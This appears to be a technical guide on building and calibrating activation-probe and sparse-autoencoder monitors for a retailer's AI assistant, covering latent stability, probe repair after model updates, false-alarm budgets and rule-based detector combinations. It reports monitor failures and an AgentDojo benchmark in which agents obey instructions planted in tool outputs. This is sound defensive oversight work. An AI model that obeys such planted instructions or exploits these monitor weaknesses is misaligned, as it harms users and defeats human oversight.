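A latent that reappears in 20 of 20 runs may have a true probability of reappearing of only 86%. Supporting a claim of 95% takes at least 59 runs, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05 (it is 0.051 for 58 runs and 0.048 for 59).

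| Reappearances | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 92 of 93 | 95% |

These bounds apply to a latent that the retailer chose before the test. If 1,000 latents each had a true probability of 86%, about 49 of them would reappear in all 20 runs by luck. Anyone who searches the dictionary for latents that reappeared in every run will also find these lucky ones, and should check the selected latents on new runs.

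The runs also have to vary the factor that the stability claim covers. For example, training with twenty seeds on the same data doesn't test whether features stay stable on new data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that changing as little as 5% or 10% of the training data made SAEs for image models about as unstable as changing the seed did.

### Different latents in the same subspace

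A latent from one SAE can fail to reappear in another even though both learned the same structure. Suppose a feature fills a plane, and one SAE covers it with three latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another has its three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each latent is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none counts as a match. But both sets span the same plane, so a subspace detector built from either would give the same scores.

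Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They measured the effective rank of each group of latents, roughly the number of dimensions over which its directions spread. Unstable latents spread over 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable latents spread over about 80%. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also described other runs' unstable latents almost as well as those runs' own main directions did.

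To show how this could happen, the researchers created artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. The plane itself was much more reproducible. The researchers say that features sharing a plane can be enough to produce unstable latents, but that this may not explain all the unstable latents in real models.

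This result is of limited use for a bank because the unstable latents in GPT-2 together spread over some 450 to 500 dimensions. A subspace that large would overlap considerably with almost any other subspace, and it would be far too large for a subspace detector. The retailer should instead look for a small group of latents that respond to one feature, such as the days of the week, and check whether each new run produces a group that spans the same few dimensions.

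Another option is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Its best single latents were also slightly more accurate in classification tests (67.3% versus 65.6%). This method requires training several SAEs first.

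### Why one study found 30% and the other 75%

The two main figures measure the same kind of quantity. The reappearance probability, averaged over all latents, is the average share of one SAE's latents that another SAE also contains, so training 96 SAEs instead of two does not by itself raise the figure.

However, Paulo and Belrose counted latents as matching only if both their directions and their rows of U agreed, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions. The extra requirement can only lower the share of latents that match. Checks in both studies showed that pairing latents one to one made little difference.

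Llama 3 8B is also much larger than GPT-2, and its SAEs had eight times as many latents and were trained on activations from a feedforward network instead of the residual stream. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, smaller models and smaller SAEs tended to have more shared latents. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable latents in Gemma-2-2B than in GPT-2. Nobody has separated these causes, so the retailer can't use either figure to predict how stable its own SAE will be.

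### Changing the dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found that latents reappeared less often as the dictionary grew, but the results of Gerasimov and colleagues are more mixed. The table gives the share of unstable latents in comparisons between SAEs of the same size.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
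| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

A latent that reappears in every run at one dictionary size may still be missing at another, because larger dictionaries split features and smaller ones merge them. The retailer can check this by training SAEs with half as many and twice as many latents and comparing which labelled replies their latents flag. If the payment latent splits into two narrower ones in the larger SAE, the replies flagged by either should be nearly the same as those flagged by the original. If no small group of latents matches the original in this way, the original was probably a product of the dictionary size.

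### Matching latents by their effects

Two latents can have the same direction but be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing latents from two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the change in its output, then repeated this with the latent's closest match in an SAE trained from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

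Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random directions. Every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both the directions and the rows of U, but many pairs with such cosines failed, including 208 of 512 in the setting with the lowest pass rate.

The output test is expensive because it runs the later layers again for every latent. Li's cheaper alternative compares what the two latents add at their own layer:

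error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activation strengths across all tokens, and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. When r is 1, a pair with both cosines at 0.95 has an error of 0.195 and passes, while a pair with both at 0.9 has an error of 0.38 and fails.

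This formula also shows that a cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. For given cosines, the error is lowest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². Passing therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87, so two latents whose directions have a cosine of 0.7 always fail.

The rule that needs less computation gave a different result from the output test on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li devised it after seeing the main results, but it performed nearly as well on new images and new latents. The study didn't test language models, so the pass rates may not apply to the retailer's assistant.

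Either latent can be used for an alarm if both are active on the same replies, even if removing one would affect the model differently from removing the other. Li's full test is useful when the retailer also wants to use the latent to change the assistant's behaviour.

### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE to reduce instability. Each latent's direction must be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of the centres of activation clusters. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. They measured stability as the average cosine after the best one-to-one matching. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a Top-K SAE, and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

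Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that most of this stability comes from how training starts. Every archetypal run starts with the same cluster centres as its directions, while each ordinary SAE run starts with different random directions. To test this explanation, Brzozowski and Chung changed the starting directions and the constraint separately. The table gives the average distance (one minus the cosine) between matched latents, so lower values mean greater stability.

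| SAE | Starting directions | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | random | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| archetypal | cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| ordinary | cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal SAEs for Pythia-160M from random directions and found them less stable than ordinary SAEs with the same starting point. The distance from each latent to its nearest counterpart in another run fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs.

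They raise a second problem with the cosine. If activations have a large average, all the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction, so they appear similar. Subtracting the average from Pythia's activations reduced the mean cosine between centres from 0.36 to almost zero. The published code for archetypal SAEs doesn't subtract the average, although the paper describes a step that would have had the same effect.

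These tests cover only one class of images and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings. They don't address Fel and colleagues' other results, such as better recovery of known objects from artificial images. But they still show that the original comparison did not isolate the effect of the constraint.

Comparisons of public SAEs can also be misleading if the SAEs share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. A test of whether latents reappear therefore needs SAEs with different random starting weights. A retailer that only wants its labelled latents to stay in place when it retrains an SAE can instead start from the same directions each time. This makes the detectors more consistent, but it isn't evidence that the latents represent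 real features.

### What happens when the model changes

Trained probes avoid most of these problems until the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and kept them frozen while the models changed. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a request deserves a refusal. Duan tested them at six layers after up to twelve updates, for 2,520 combinations in all.

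Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
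| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantizing the model barely affected the probes, but fine-tuning it often made them work less well. Merging the weights added by fine-tuning into the model made no difference, so the decline came from the fine-tuning itself rather than from running the added weights separately.

The type of feature mattered almost as much. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for the personal information probes, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. Duan suggests that specific details, such as personal data, may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning moves easily. The retailer's payment probe detects similar details and may be equally fragile.

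Even when AUROC drops only slightly, the TPR can fall much more at the thresholds a monitor would use. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. The 10-point drop applies if someone resets the threshold after the update to keep the FPR at 1%. With the old threshold, the FPR could change as well.

Most of these probes run on the user's prompt, while the retailer's probes run on the assistant's responses. In a smaller test of 12 combinations, the AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and 0.030 for probes on prompts.

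### Repairing a probe without new labels

Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erasing it. New probes that Duan trained on the fine-tuned models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

A cheaper repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and used the pairs of activations to fit a matrix A that turns a new activation h′ into an estimate of the old one. The old probe then reads Ah′. For a linear probe, this amounts to a new direction:

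w·(Ah′) = (Aᵀw)·h′

The retailer can therefore compute Aᵀw once, and the repaired probe takes no more computation to run than the old one. The same matrix works for every probe on a given layer, so a single repair could restore all fifty probes.

Duan tested this on 216 combinations and repaired all 111 that needed it. The definition of "repaired" was generous, since a probe only had to recover half its lost AUROC or return to above 0.70. One that fell from 0.98 to 0.65 and returned to 0.71 would count. The actual results were much better. The personal information probes recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmful request probes also returned to their original level. Matrices fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes perform worse, as expected if the method relies on real correspondences.

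The study covers only two fairly small models and light fine-tuning. A supplier may replace the model with one trained from scratch instead of fine-tuning it. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that, among nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds, one model's SAE failed badly when used unchanged on another. After such a replacement, the retailer should run its labelled texts through the new model and fit new probes.

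### A routine for retesting and refitting

1. **Save a reference set.** For each detector, keep labelled texts that played no part in fitting it. Also save several thousand ordinary replies with their activations from the current model, because the supplier may withdraw that model before anyone can fit a repair matrix.

2. **Check for unannounced changes.** Run a few of the saved replies through the model every day and compare the scores with the saved ones. If the weights haven't changed, the scores should be almost identical.

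3. **Retest after every change to the weights.** All fifty probes can share one pass over the reference set, so there is little reason to test only some of them. Use the saved replies, not new ones, so that only the model differs. (A shift in what customers write needs a separate test on fresh conversations.)

4. **Compare case by case.** Suppose the payment probe caught 88 of 100 requests before the update and catches 80 now. If it lost ten and gained two, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction only 2% of the time. If it lost 20 and gained 12, the figure is 11%, and the retailer should test more examples before deciding.

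5. **Try the cheapest repair first.** Fit the matrix A, reset the threshold, and retest on labelled texts that weren't used to fit A or set the threshold. If the probe still misses too much, refit it on the labelled training examples. If that fails too, try other layers and a nonlinear probe, then look for situations in which the new model seems to represent the feature differently.

6. **Treat a retrained SAE as a new set of detectors.** Match its latents to the old ones by the replies on which they are active, and read a sample before reusing any label. If a latent has no good match, train a probe on the replies that people confirmed as correct alarms, together with hard negatives and examples the latent missed.

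## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms over the whole bank

A fitted or repaired probe still needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. The retailer has to choose thresholds for fifty probes, and the same few people will read all the alarms.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a monitor uses only one, usually where false alarms are rare. Three probes that all have an AUROC of 0.95 can behave very differently there:

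| How the scores are distributed | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the replies without the feature score above every reply with it, and the rest score below | 0% | 100% |
| both groups follow bell curves of equal width | 50% | 75% |
| 5% of the replies with the feature score below every reply without it, and the rest score above | 95% | 95% |

A payment probe that responds more strongly to greeting cards than to real payment requests would resemble the first row. Improving a monitor's AUROC can also make it worse at its threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, retrained a monitor that predicts refusals to do well at FPRs below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version tuned for 5% did much worse than the original (57%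 against 72%), so the experiment shows that AUROC and performance at a threshold can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't establish a better training method.

An AUROC for whole responses also does not measure when the alarm comes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that repeat themselves in a loop until they reach the length limit. For the open model Apertus-8B, they compared a linear probe, a probe that reads a slightly retrained copy of the model, and a rule that flags only the last token of any response that reaches the limit. The AUROCs were 0.9994, 0.9991 and 0.9990. At thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, the linear probe flagged 19% of the 256 tokens just before the loop, the probe on the retrained copy flagged 52%, and the length rule flagged none.

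On Mistral-7B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.992, but its first alarm came before the loop in only 26% of the looping responses it flagged. If the retailer wants to stop a reply before the customer sees a request for a card number, it should count only the alarms that come in time.

### The unit, the budget and the threshold

Gao and De Negri's group set thresholds in much the same way, which the retailer can follow in four steps:

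1. **Choose the unit on which an alarm costs something.** This could be a reply, a conversation or a customer. The retailer's staff open the whole conversation whenever any part of it raises an alarm, so the unit is the conversation.
2. **Set a false-alarm budget.** This is the largest acceptable share of harmless units that raise an alarm.
3. **Take the highest score in each harmless unit.** A conversation with twelve replies contributes one number, because one high score is enough to trigger a review.
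4. **Set the lowest threshold that stays within the budget, then lock it.** Only after that should anyone look at the test data.

A harmless conversation here is one that staff have no reason to review. The retailer can exclude payment requests at checkout from this calculation, since a rule that combines two detectors can filter them out. The retailer must also use harmless conversations that the probes were not trained on.

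The budget should depend on how many alarms people can handle, which requires converting rates into alarms per day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) makes this conversion for an industrial plant where a detector decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. An FPR of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and an FPR of 1% about 29. If the retailer has 10,000 conversations a day and its staff can review 50 false alarms a day, its budget for the whole bank is 0.5%. The 5% budget common in research would produce 500 false alarms a day.

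When a miss is worse than a false alarm, one can instead set a limit on misses and accept however many false alarms result. Measuring the miss rate requires enough real cases, which the retailer has for payment requests but not for medical advice.

### How false alarms compound

Suppose a harmless conversation gives n probes one chance each to raise a false alarm, and each does so with probability p. If the probes are independent, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

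1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| FPR of each probe | 1 probe | 10 probes | 50 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Fifty probes that each look accurate at an FPR of 1% would together flag 39.5% of harmless conversations, or nearly 4,000 a day. At 0.1% each, they would flag 4.9%. False alarms also accumulate when each probe has several chances to fire within a conversation, as when taking its maximum score over many tokens. If the 1% applied to each reply, the fifty probes would have 500 chances to raise a false alarm in a ten-reply conversation and would flag 99.3% of harmless conversations of that length.

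Real probes are not independent, but the combined false alarm rate still lies between p and np. It equals p when all the probes raise false alarms on the same conversations, and np when no two probes raise a false alarm on the same conversation. Fifty probes at 1% each therefore flag between 1% and 50% of harmless conversations. *ReAP* (2026), which joins two separately calibrated failure monitors, uses the upper bound because that bound doesn't assume independence, but also measures the combined rate on held-out data.

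The range is too wide for planning, and the right value depends on the detectors. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on detecting watermarks in text, reports that searching over six ways of splitting the text into tokens raised the false positive rate nearly as much as six independent tests would. The retailer's probes probably overlap more, since its payment and refund probes respond to some of the same replies. The retailer can find the right value only by counting flagged conversations.

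### How many harmless conversations the threshold needs

Suppose the retailer records the highest score in each of m harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the largest of these m numbers. None of these conversations exceeds the threshold, but new ones may.

Let α be the budget. The true FPR exceeds α only if the threshold is too low, which means that none of the m conversations came from the top α of all harmless conversations. Each avoids that top group with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this risk at or below δ, the retailer needs

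(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, so m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality reverses in the last step because log(1 − α) is negative. With δ = 5%, the minimum numbers are:

| Budget | False alarms a day in 10,000 harmless conversations | Harmless conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |

The same calculation also gave 59 in the test of whether a latent reappears in at least 95% of training runs.

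Choosing the threshold that flags exactly 5% of the calibration conversations does not reliably keep the true FPR at or below 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this approach on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 examples each, and the true FPR exceeded 5% in about half of them. This is expected, because a sample is about as likely to contain too few high scores as too many.

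Their solution is to let fewer calibration examples exceed the threshold than the budget suggests. If the threshold is the r-th highest harmless score, the true FPR exceeds α only when fewer than r of the m examples came from the top α. The binomial distribution gives the chance of this, and one picks the largest r for which it is at most δ. For a 5% budget, this gives:

| Harmless conversations | May exceed the threshold | Share |
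|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 372 | 11 | 3.0% |
| 2,995 | about 130 | 4.3% |

More conversations allow a lower threshold, which catches more real cases within the same budget. But they can't help a probe whose scores on real cases overlap with its scores on harmless ones.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this kind of guarantee with a weaker one, in which the FPR stays within the budget on average over possible calibration sets. The weaker guarantee requires

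(false alarms in calibration + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

If the threshold produces no false alarms in calibration, 19 harmless conversations are enough for a 5% budget and 999 for a 0.1% budget. The retailer will calibrate each version of its bank only once, so it has good reason to prefer the stronger guarantee, which limits the risk that this particular threshold is bad.

Both guarantees require independent conversations similar to those the monitor will run on, so ten paraphrases of one conversation count as one. With too few conversations, the only sound options are a larger false-alarm budget or no alarm.

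When the feature is rare, the retailer can collect 2,995 harmless conversations by drawing them at random from its logs and scoring them all. Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so staff need to read only the few top-scoring conversations and remove any real cases.

### A budget for each probe or one for the bank

The simplest way to keep the whole bank's false-alarm probability within α is to allow each of k probes α/k, as with the seven delivery-day probes. This is the Bonferroni correction, which follows from the upper bound np. The Šidák correction, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), allows each probe slightly more, but *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that it is valid for independent detectors and may not be for others. The difference hardly matters here. For fifty probes and a total of 5%, Bonferroni allows 0.1% each and Šidák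 allows 0.103%.

The drawback of separate budgets is that they need a lot of calibration data. A 0.1% budget requires 2,995 harmless conversations, although all fifty probes can share them. That number gives 95% confidence for each probe separately. To be 95% confident that all fifty are within budget, the retailer also has to divide δ by 50, which raises the number to 6,905.

The retailer can instead treat the whole bank as one detector. It puts the probes on a common scale by subtracting each probe's average harmless score and dividing by its standard deviation, both estimated on separate conversations. It then takes the highest standardised score that any probe gives in a conversation and sets one threshold for that score. With this method, 59 harmless conversations are enough for a total false-alarm budget of 5%, and 598 are enough for the retailer's 0.5%. Giving each probe its own budget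 would take almost 30,000 conversations for the same 0.5% total.

Calibrating the threshold on each conversation's highest score also accounts for dependence between probes, because several probes firing on the same harmless conversation count as one false alarm. Suppose all fifty probes have normally distributed scores on harmless conversations, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. A Bonferroni correction for a total false alarm rate of 5% sets each threshold at 3.09 standard deviations, which would flag only 2.8% of harmless conversations. Calibrating on the highest score lowers the threshold to 2.88, and a probe whose feature has strength 4 then catches 87% of cases instead of 82%.

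Physicists who search for gravitational waves set thresholds for banks of matched filters by considering the largest output of the whole bank. Croce, Demma and colleagues, in *Correlator Bank Detection of GW chirps. False-Alarm Probability, Template Density and Thresholds*, compare this output with a threshold chosen for a given false-alarm probability. They prove that treating the filters as independent never makes the threshold too low, though it can make it too high. In statistics, the Westfall–Young procedure similarly uses resampling to estimate how high the largest of many test results gets by chance. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) simulated one pattern of correlated tests with a 5% target and found that the chance of any false positive was 3% to 4% with Westfall–Young and less than 2% with Bonferroni.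 *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) also attributes the procedure's advantage to dependence between the tests.

Calibrating the highest score on held-out data gains little over a formula that assumes independence when the detectors are nearly independent. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of detecting unusual images, the formula was only slightly more cautious. The study combines quantiles (positions in the ranking of normal scores) rather than standardised scores. Quantiles may suit a bank better if some probes occasionally produce extreme scores, because with standardised scores those probes will determine the threshold for all the others. However, estimating extreme quantiles takes a lot of data.

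A single threshold has other drawbacks. It gives a false alarm about a delivery day the same weight as one about medical advice. The retailer also has to recalibrate the threshold whenever it adds or refits a probe. A compromise is to give the few most important probes their own false-alarm budget and set one threshold on the highest score among the rest. If the payment-request probe gets 0.2% and the other 49 probes share 0.3%, the total false-alarm rate stays within 0.5%, however the scores depend on one another.

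### Why most alarms about rare features are false

Most alarms can be false even when the probe stays within the budget. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains medical advice, and the probe catches 90% of these at an FPR of 1%. In ten days the retailer has 100,000 conversations, ten of which contain medical advice. The probe catches nine of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so under 1% of its alarms are correct.

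In general, if π is the share of conversations that contain the feature, the precision (the share of alarms that are true) is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed cases. The table gives the results for ten days, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| FPR | TPR | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
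|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 4.6 | 10 | 31% |

A test set in which half the conversations contain the feature would hide the problem, as it would for the precision of latents. The retailer should therefore recalculate this share using its own estimate of how common the feature is.

The choice of threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. If staff review each flagged conversation, reading 100 false alarms to find seven cases of medical advice may be worthwhile. If an alarm blocks the reply, the same threshold needlessly interrupts about fourteen customers for every case it stops.

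### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied the whole procedure to four existing or newly built benchmarks, to see whether good probe scores would produce usable alarms.

- **Models Under Pressure** asks whether an input is high-stakes, using data from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.
- **LASR** asks whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
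- **AgentDojo** gives an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B a task that involves tools, and plants an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. The monitor reads the activations just after this and predicts whether the agent will obey the instruction.
- **ST-WebAgentBench** asks whether an agent will fail at a task in a web program for managing customer records.

In each setting, Gao compared a classifier that used only the visible text, a probe on activations, and a joint monitor that used both. He fixed the thresholds for 5% and 10% budgets with 95% confidence before running the final tests. The table gives results for the joint monitors and for a secondary AgentDojo probe that read the average activation.

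| Monitor | AUROC | Harmless units for calibration | FPR and TPR, 5% budget | FPR and TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 100 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 0.922 | 100 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

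At the 5% budget, the AgentDojo probe with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. This is partly because the AUROC treats every attempt separately, while false alarms were counted per case. Each case consisted of ten planned attempts, and a single safe attempt with a high score made the whole case a false alarm, so the threshold had to exceed the highest safe score in nearly every case. When Gao recalculated the results for different numbers of attempts, the text-only classifier's TPR at the 5% budget fell from 36% with one attempt to 5% with ten. The mix of cases also changed, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of retrying.

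A second failure appeared at the 10% budget. The joint monitor flagged 20.0% of harmless AgentDojo cases, and the main activation probe flagged 18.7%, or 14 of 75. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of the probe flagging 14 or more would have been only 0.17%. The test tasks evidently differed from the calibration tasks in a way the threshold didn't account for.

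ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless units, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% budget, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. As a result, the monitor raised no false alarms, but counting that as an FPR of zero would be misleading.

The results for the first two benchmarks are more encouraging than they look from the 64% TPR at a 5% budget alone. The Models Under Pressure monitor flagged only 0.7% of harmless inputs. With 69 calibration inputs, its threshold had to be the highest harmless score. A larger set might have allowed a lower threshold and raised the TPR, but more calibration data did not solve the problem for LASR. Adding activations to the text-only classifier raised the TPR at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% for Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% for LASR, but didn't help on AgentDojo.

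Gao concludes that none of the four monitors qualified as a valid alarm. That verdict depends partly on his own requirement of an 80% TPR at both budgets, which he describes as a rule for this project rather than a general standard. Other limits affect how far the results apply:

- He had already seen earlier results for Models Under Pressure and LASR when he designed the analysis, and 207 of the 969 LASR test requests also appeared in its training data. On the other 762, the TPR at the 5% budget was 71%, almost the same.
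- AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, two short of the minimum he had set in advance. The test covered one attack, one layer of one model and four groups of tasks.
- An agent that runs each task once, or stops at the first alarm, would need its own calibration.
- He did not measure what reviewing or blocking would cost.

These four settings show that an activation monitor can fail because it has too little calibration data, because its highest scores on harmless inputs overlap with its scores on real cases, or because its threshold doesn't carry over to new data. The retailer would need a different remedy for each. The settings were chosen for different reasons, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail.

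### Whether the budget holds in use

Thresholds can also carry over well to new prompts. De Negri and colleagues calibrated theirs to a 5% false-alarm rate, and every probe then flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of normal responses to new prompts from the same sources. On two entirely held-out sources, the rate fell below 1%, but the linear probes for Llama and Mistral also gave less warning there. Their first alarm came before the loop in only 20% and 12% of cases, respectively.

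Schirmer and colleagues tested false alarm budgets on text as a model writes it. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold, which amounts to calibrating on each output's lowest score. The scores came from separate models that check the output, so the results are evidence about the thresholds rather than about activation probes. On mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, the false alarm rates stayed within the chosen budgets. The fixed threshold was competitive with a method that fits a separate classifier for every step, and it raised alarms earlier.

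The monitor detected nearly all harmful responses when its scores came from a checking model trained for that task, but fewer than 80% of harmful conversations when they came from a general-purpose model. Schirmer and colleagues name as a limitation that a fixed threshold does not adjust for scores that tend to rise or fall as a text gets longer.

False alarms can also be concentrated in some groups even when the average rate is within budget. In AgentDojo, the text-only classifier at the 5% budget flagged 3% of harmless cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging program Slack. The retailer could find that its French customers trigger most of the false alarms. It can check by counting false alarms by language, product and conversation length, and then calibrate separately for any group that has enough harmless conversations.

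When features are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the share of conversations flagged is almost the same as the FPR. The retailer can therefore check false alarms against the budget without labels. If a bank with a budget of 50 false alarms a day starts raising 120, either the conversations have changed or there is a real problem, and reading a few dozen of the alarms should show which. A drop in the TPR would not be visible in the alarm count, so the retailer still has to run known cases through the bank to find out what it misses.

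## Combining detectors into a decision

A conversation goes to the retailer's staff whenever any of the fifty probes scores above its threshold, set as described above. But many decisions depend on more than one feature, such as whether the assistant asked for a card number and whether the customer was at checkout. The retailer can write a rule that combines the detectors' outputs, train a classifier on their scores, or use the probes to choose which conversations a more expensive model should check.

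| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| written rule | fewer false alarms if the detectors make different mistakes, but misses whatever its author didn't foresee | almost no computation, and no examples of the combination needed to write it | shows which detectors fired, and where |
| trained combination | can add up weak evidence, but may learn accidental patterns | almost no computation, but needs labelled examples of the final decision | weights are visible but hard to read when detectors overlap |
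| cascade | can match or beat the expensive model, but loses every case the probes don't pass on | the expensive model runs on a small share of conversations | harder, because the final score comes from a large model |

### Writing a rule

The retailer's most useful rule is probably "asks for payment details and not at checkout". Suppose 1,000 conversations a day contain a proper payment request at checkout. If the payment probe detects 90% of them and a checkout probe recognizes 90% of checkouts, the rule raises 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90 false alarms a day, which is over the budget of 50. The shop's software already records which page the customer is on, so the rule should use that record instead of a probe.

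Rules that require several features together can greatly reduce false alarms. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from such rules. Their rule for phishing (tricking people into revealing information or clicking a malicious link) requires that the model is creating content, such as an email, and that at least one of three other features is present: an instruction to click something, an instruction to provide something, or personal information.

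Suppose each detector has an FPR of 5% and the errors are independent. If a conversation contains none of the four features, the chance that at least one of B, C and D fires is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. A must fire too, so the rule's FPR is 0.05 × 0.143 = 0.7%. If all four detectors instead fire on the same harmless conversations, the rule's FPR is 5%, the same as a single detector's.

When all four features are present, the rule catches 0.9 × (1 − 0.1³) = 89.9% of cases, or 90% if the misses coincide. The results are less favourable when only some of the features are present:

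| Features in the conversation | Chance that the rule fires |
|---|---|
| none | 0.7% |
| one of B, C and D, but not A | 4.5% |
| A only | 13% |
| A and one of B, C and D | 82% |
| all four | 90% |

The 0.7% therefore applies only to conversations with nothing relevant in them. A retailer that uses its assistant to write product descriptions will have many conversations with A alone, and the rule will flag 13% of those. It will also flag most honest newsletters that ask readers to click a link, since these contain both A and B. Better detectors would flag even more of them, so fixing this second problem requires changing the rule.

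### How GAVEL works

Rozenfeld and colleagues call their features cognitive elements, and they use 23:

- **Instructions to the user:** buy, click or enter, download or install, go somewhere, grant or approve, provide or give, send or transfer.
- **Tasks:** create content, build trust, write SQL (the language of database queries).
- **Behaviours:** engage emotionally, threaten, spread hate speech, pose as a human, flatter or agree uncritically, endorse conspiracies.
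- **Topics:** taxation, incorrect SQL, electoral politics, personal information, payment tools, LGBTQ+, ethnic or racial identity.

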